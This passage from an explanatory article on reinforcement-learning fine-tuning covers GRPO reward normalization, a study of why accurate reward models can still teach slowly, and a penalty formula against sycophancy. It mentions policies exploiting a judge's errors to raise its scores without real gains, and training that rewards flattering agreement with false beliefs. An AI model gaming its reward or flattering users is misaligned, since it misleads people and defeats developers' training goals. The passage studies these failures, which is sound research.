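| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.501, 0.500, 0.500, 0.499 | 0.001, 0, 0, −0.001 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the standard deviation is also zero. Programs usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero, so the weights stay at zero. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, although a KL penalty can still pull the policy back toward the reference model. The result would be the same if all four rewards were 0 or all were 1.

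With right-or-wrong rewards, groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common when the policy is almost always right or almost always wrong. If a policy answers correctly with probability p, four answers all get the same reward with probability p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴. This is 12.5% when the policy is right half the time and 96% when it is right 1% or 99% of the time. These groups produce no update, which does little harm at 99% but leaves the policy with very little to learn from at 1%.

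### Why a more accurate judge can teach worse

A learned reward model rarely produces exact ties, but it can still give a policy's usual answers very similar scores. Accuracy doesn't prevent this because it depends only on the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can make training arbitrarily slow. Such a model might score a policy's three usual answers at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and give widely different scores only to answers that the policy almost never writes.

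The researchers tested this by treating a strong reward model as the true reward and training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several judges. Some judges learned from pairs of the policy's own answers, and some from pairs in an existing dataset. They made another by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing how it ranked the answers. They put all the judges on a common scale before comparing them.

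| Judge | Variance of its scores on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on the dataset's pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate judge with small gaps between its scores raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate judges did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned judges worked better than training on the true reward. But with longer training, the gains from learned judges leveled off sooner and could reverse as the policy exploited their errors, so accuracy still matters, especially in long runs. In another test, with public reward models, the one whose scores varied most was also inaccurate,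 and training on it raised its scores a lot without a matching rise in true reward.

The main experiment used a policy gradient that subtracts a baseline but does not divide by the spread of the rewards. GRPO, which does divide by the spread, would probably have partly compensated for the small gaps between rewards, as in the table of four answers. It would not have helped where the gaps were so small that they mostly reflected the judge's errors.

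As in SeqGAN, the update is too small or too noisy for the policy to learn from, but the cause can differ. SeqGAN's discriminator confidently classified every sample as fake, whereas a reward model may have learned only to tell apart answers that are unlike the policy's. The policy can also cause the problem by losing variety, since four nearly identical answers will get nearly identical scores.

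### How a judge comes to dominate

A discriminator can classify every text correctly while giving all the generator's samples the same low score. A reward model that gave all the policy's answers the same score would do no better than chance at predicting which of two answers a rater prefers, so it has to score them differently to reduce its loss.

Retraining a reward model on new comparisons doesn't usually let it overpower the policy. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the reward model trained on pairs of the policy's own answers had twice the score variance of the one trained on the dataset's pairs. Training a discriminator on the generator's newest samples tends to reduce the variance of its scores for them, because they all have the same label. A frozen reward model also can't get better at rejecting the policy's answers during a run.

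The risk returns if developers retrain the judge to detect the policy's replies. If Meta had responded to the goodbyes by labeling all the new policy's replies as bad and a set of approved replies as good, the judge would again have been training on real-versus-fake labels. It could have fit those labels by recognizing the policy's style and giving all its replies the same low score. This problem explains both GAD's flat groups of answers and the gate that pauses RAL's judge.

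A narrower remedy is to penalize the unwanted behavior itself. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement with false beliefs that would stop training from making it more common:

penalty = β log(M₁/M₀), or zero if this is negative

In the earlier example, where agreeing replies scored 0.5 points higher, the penalty is 0.5. Suppose three flattering replies score 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 and an honest one scores 0.5. Without the penalty, the honest reply is 0.375 below the average, so training makes it less likely. With the penalty, the scores are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and the honest reply's score equals the average. The penalty requires a detector for agreement, which could itself rely on shallow cues that the policy learns to exploit.

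The penalty also has no effect on a prompt if all four replies are flattering. Each loses 0.5 points, so the differences between them stay the same and GRPO makes the same update as before. If the policy has already stopped giving honest replies, developers would first have to reintroduce them, for example by fine-tuning the policy on honest replies written by people.
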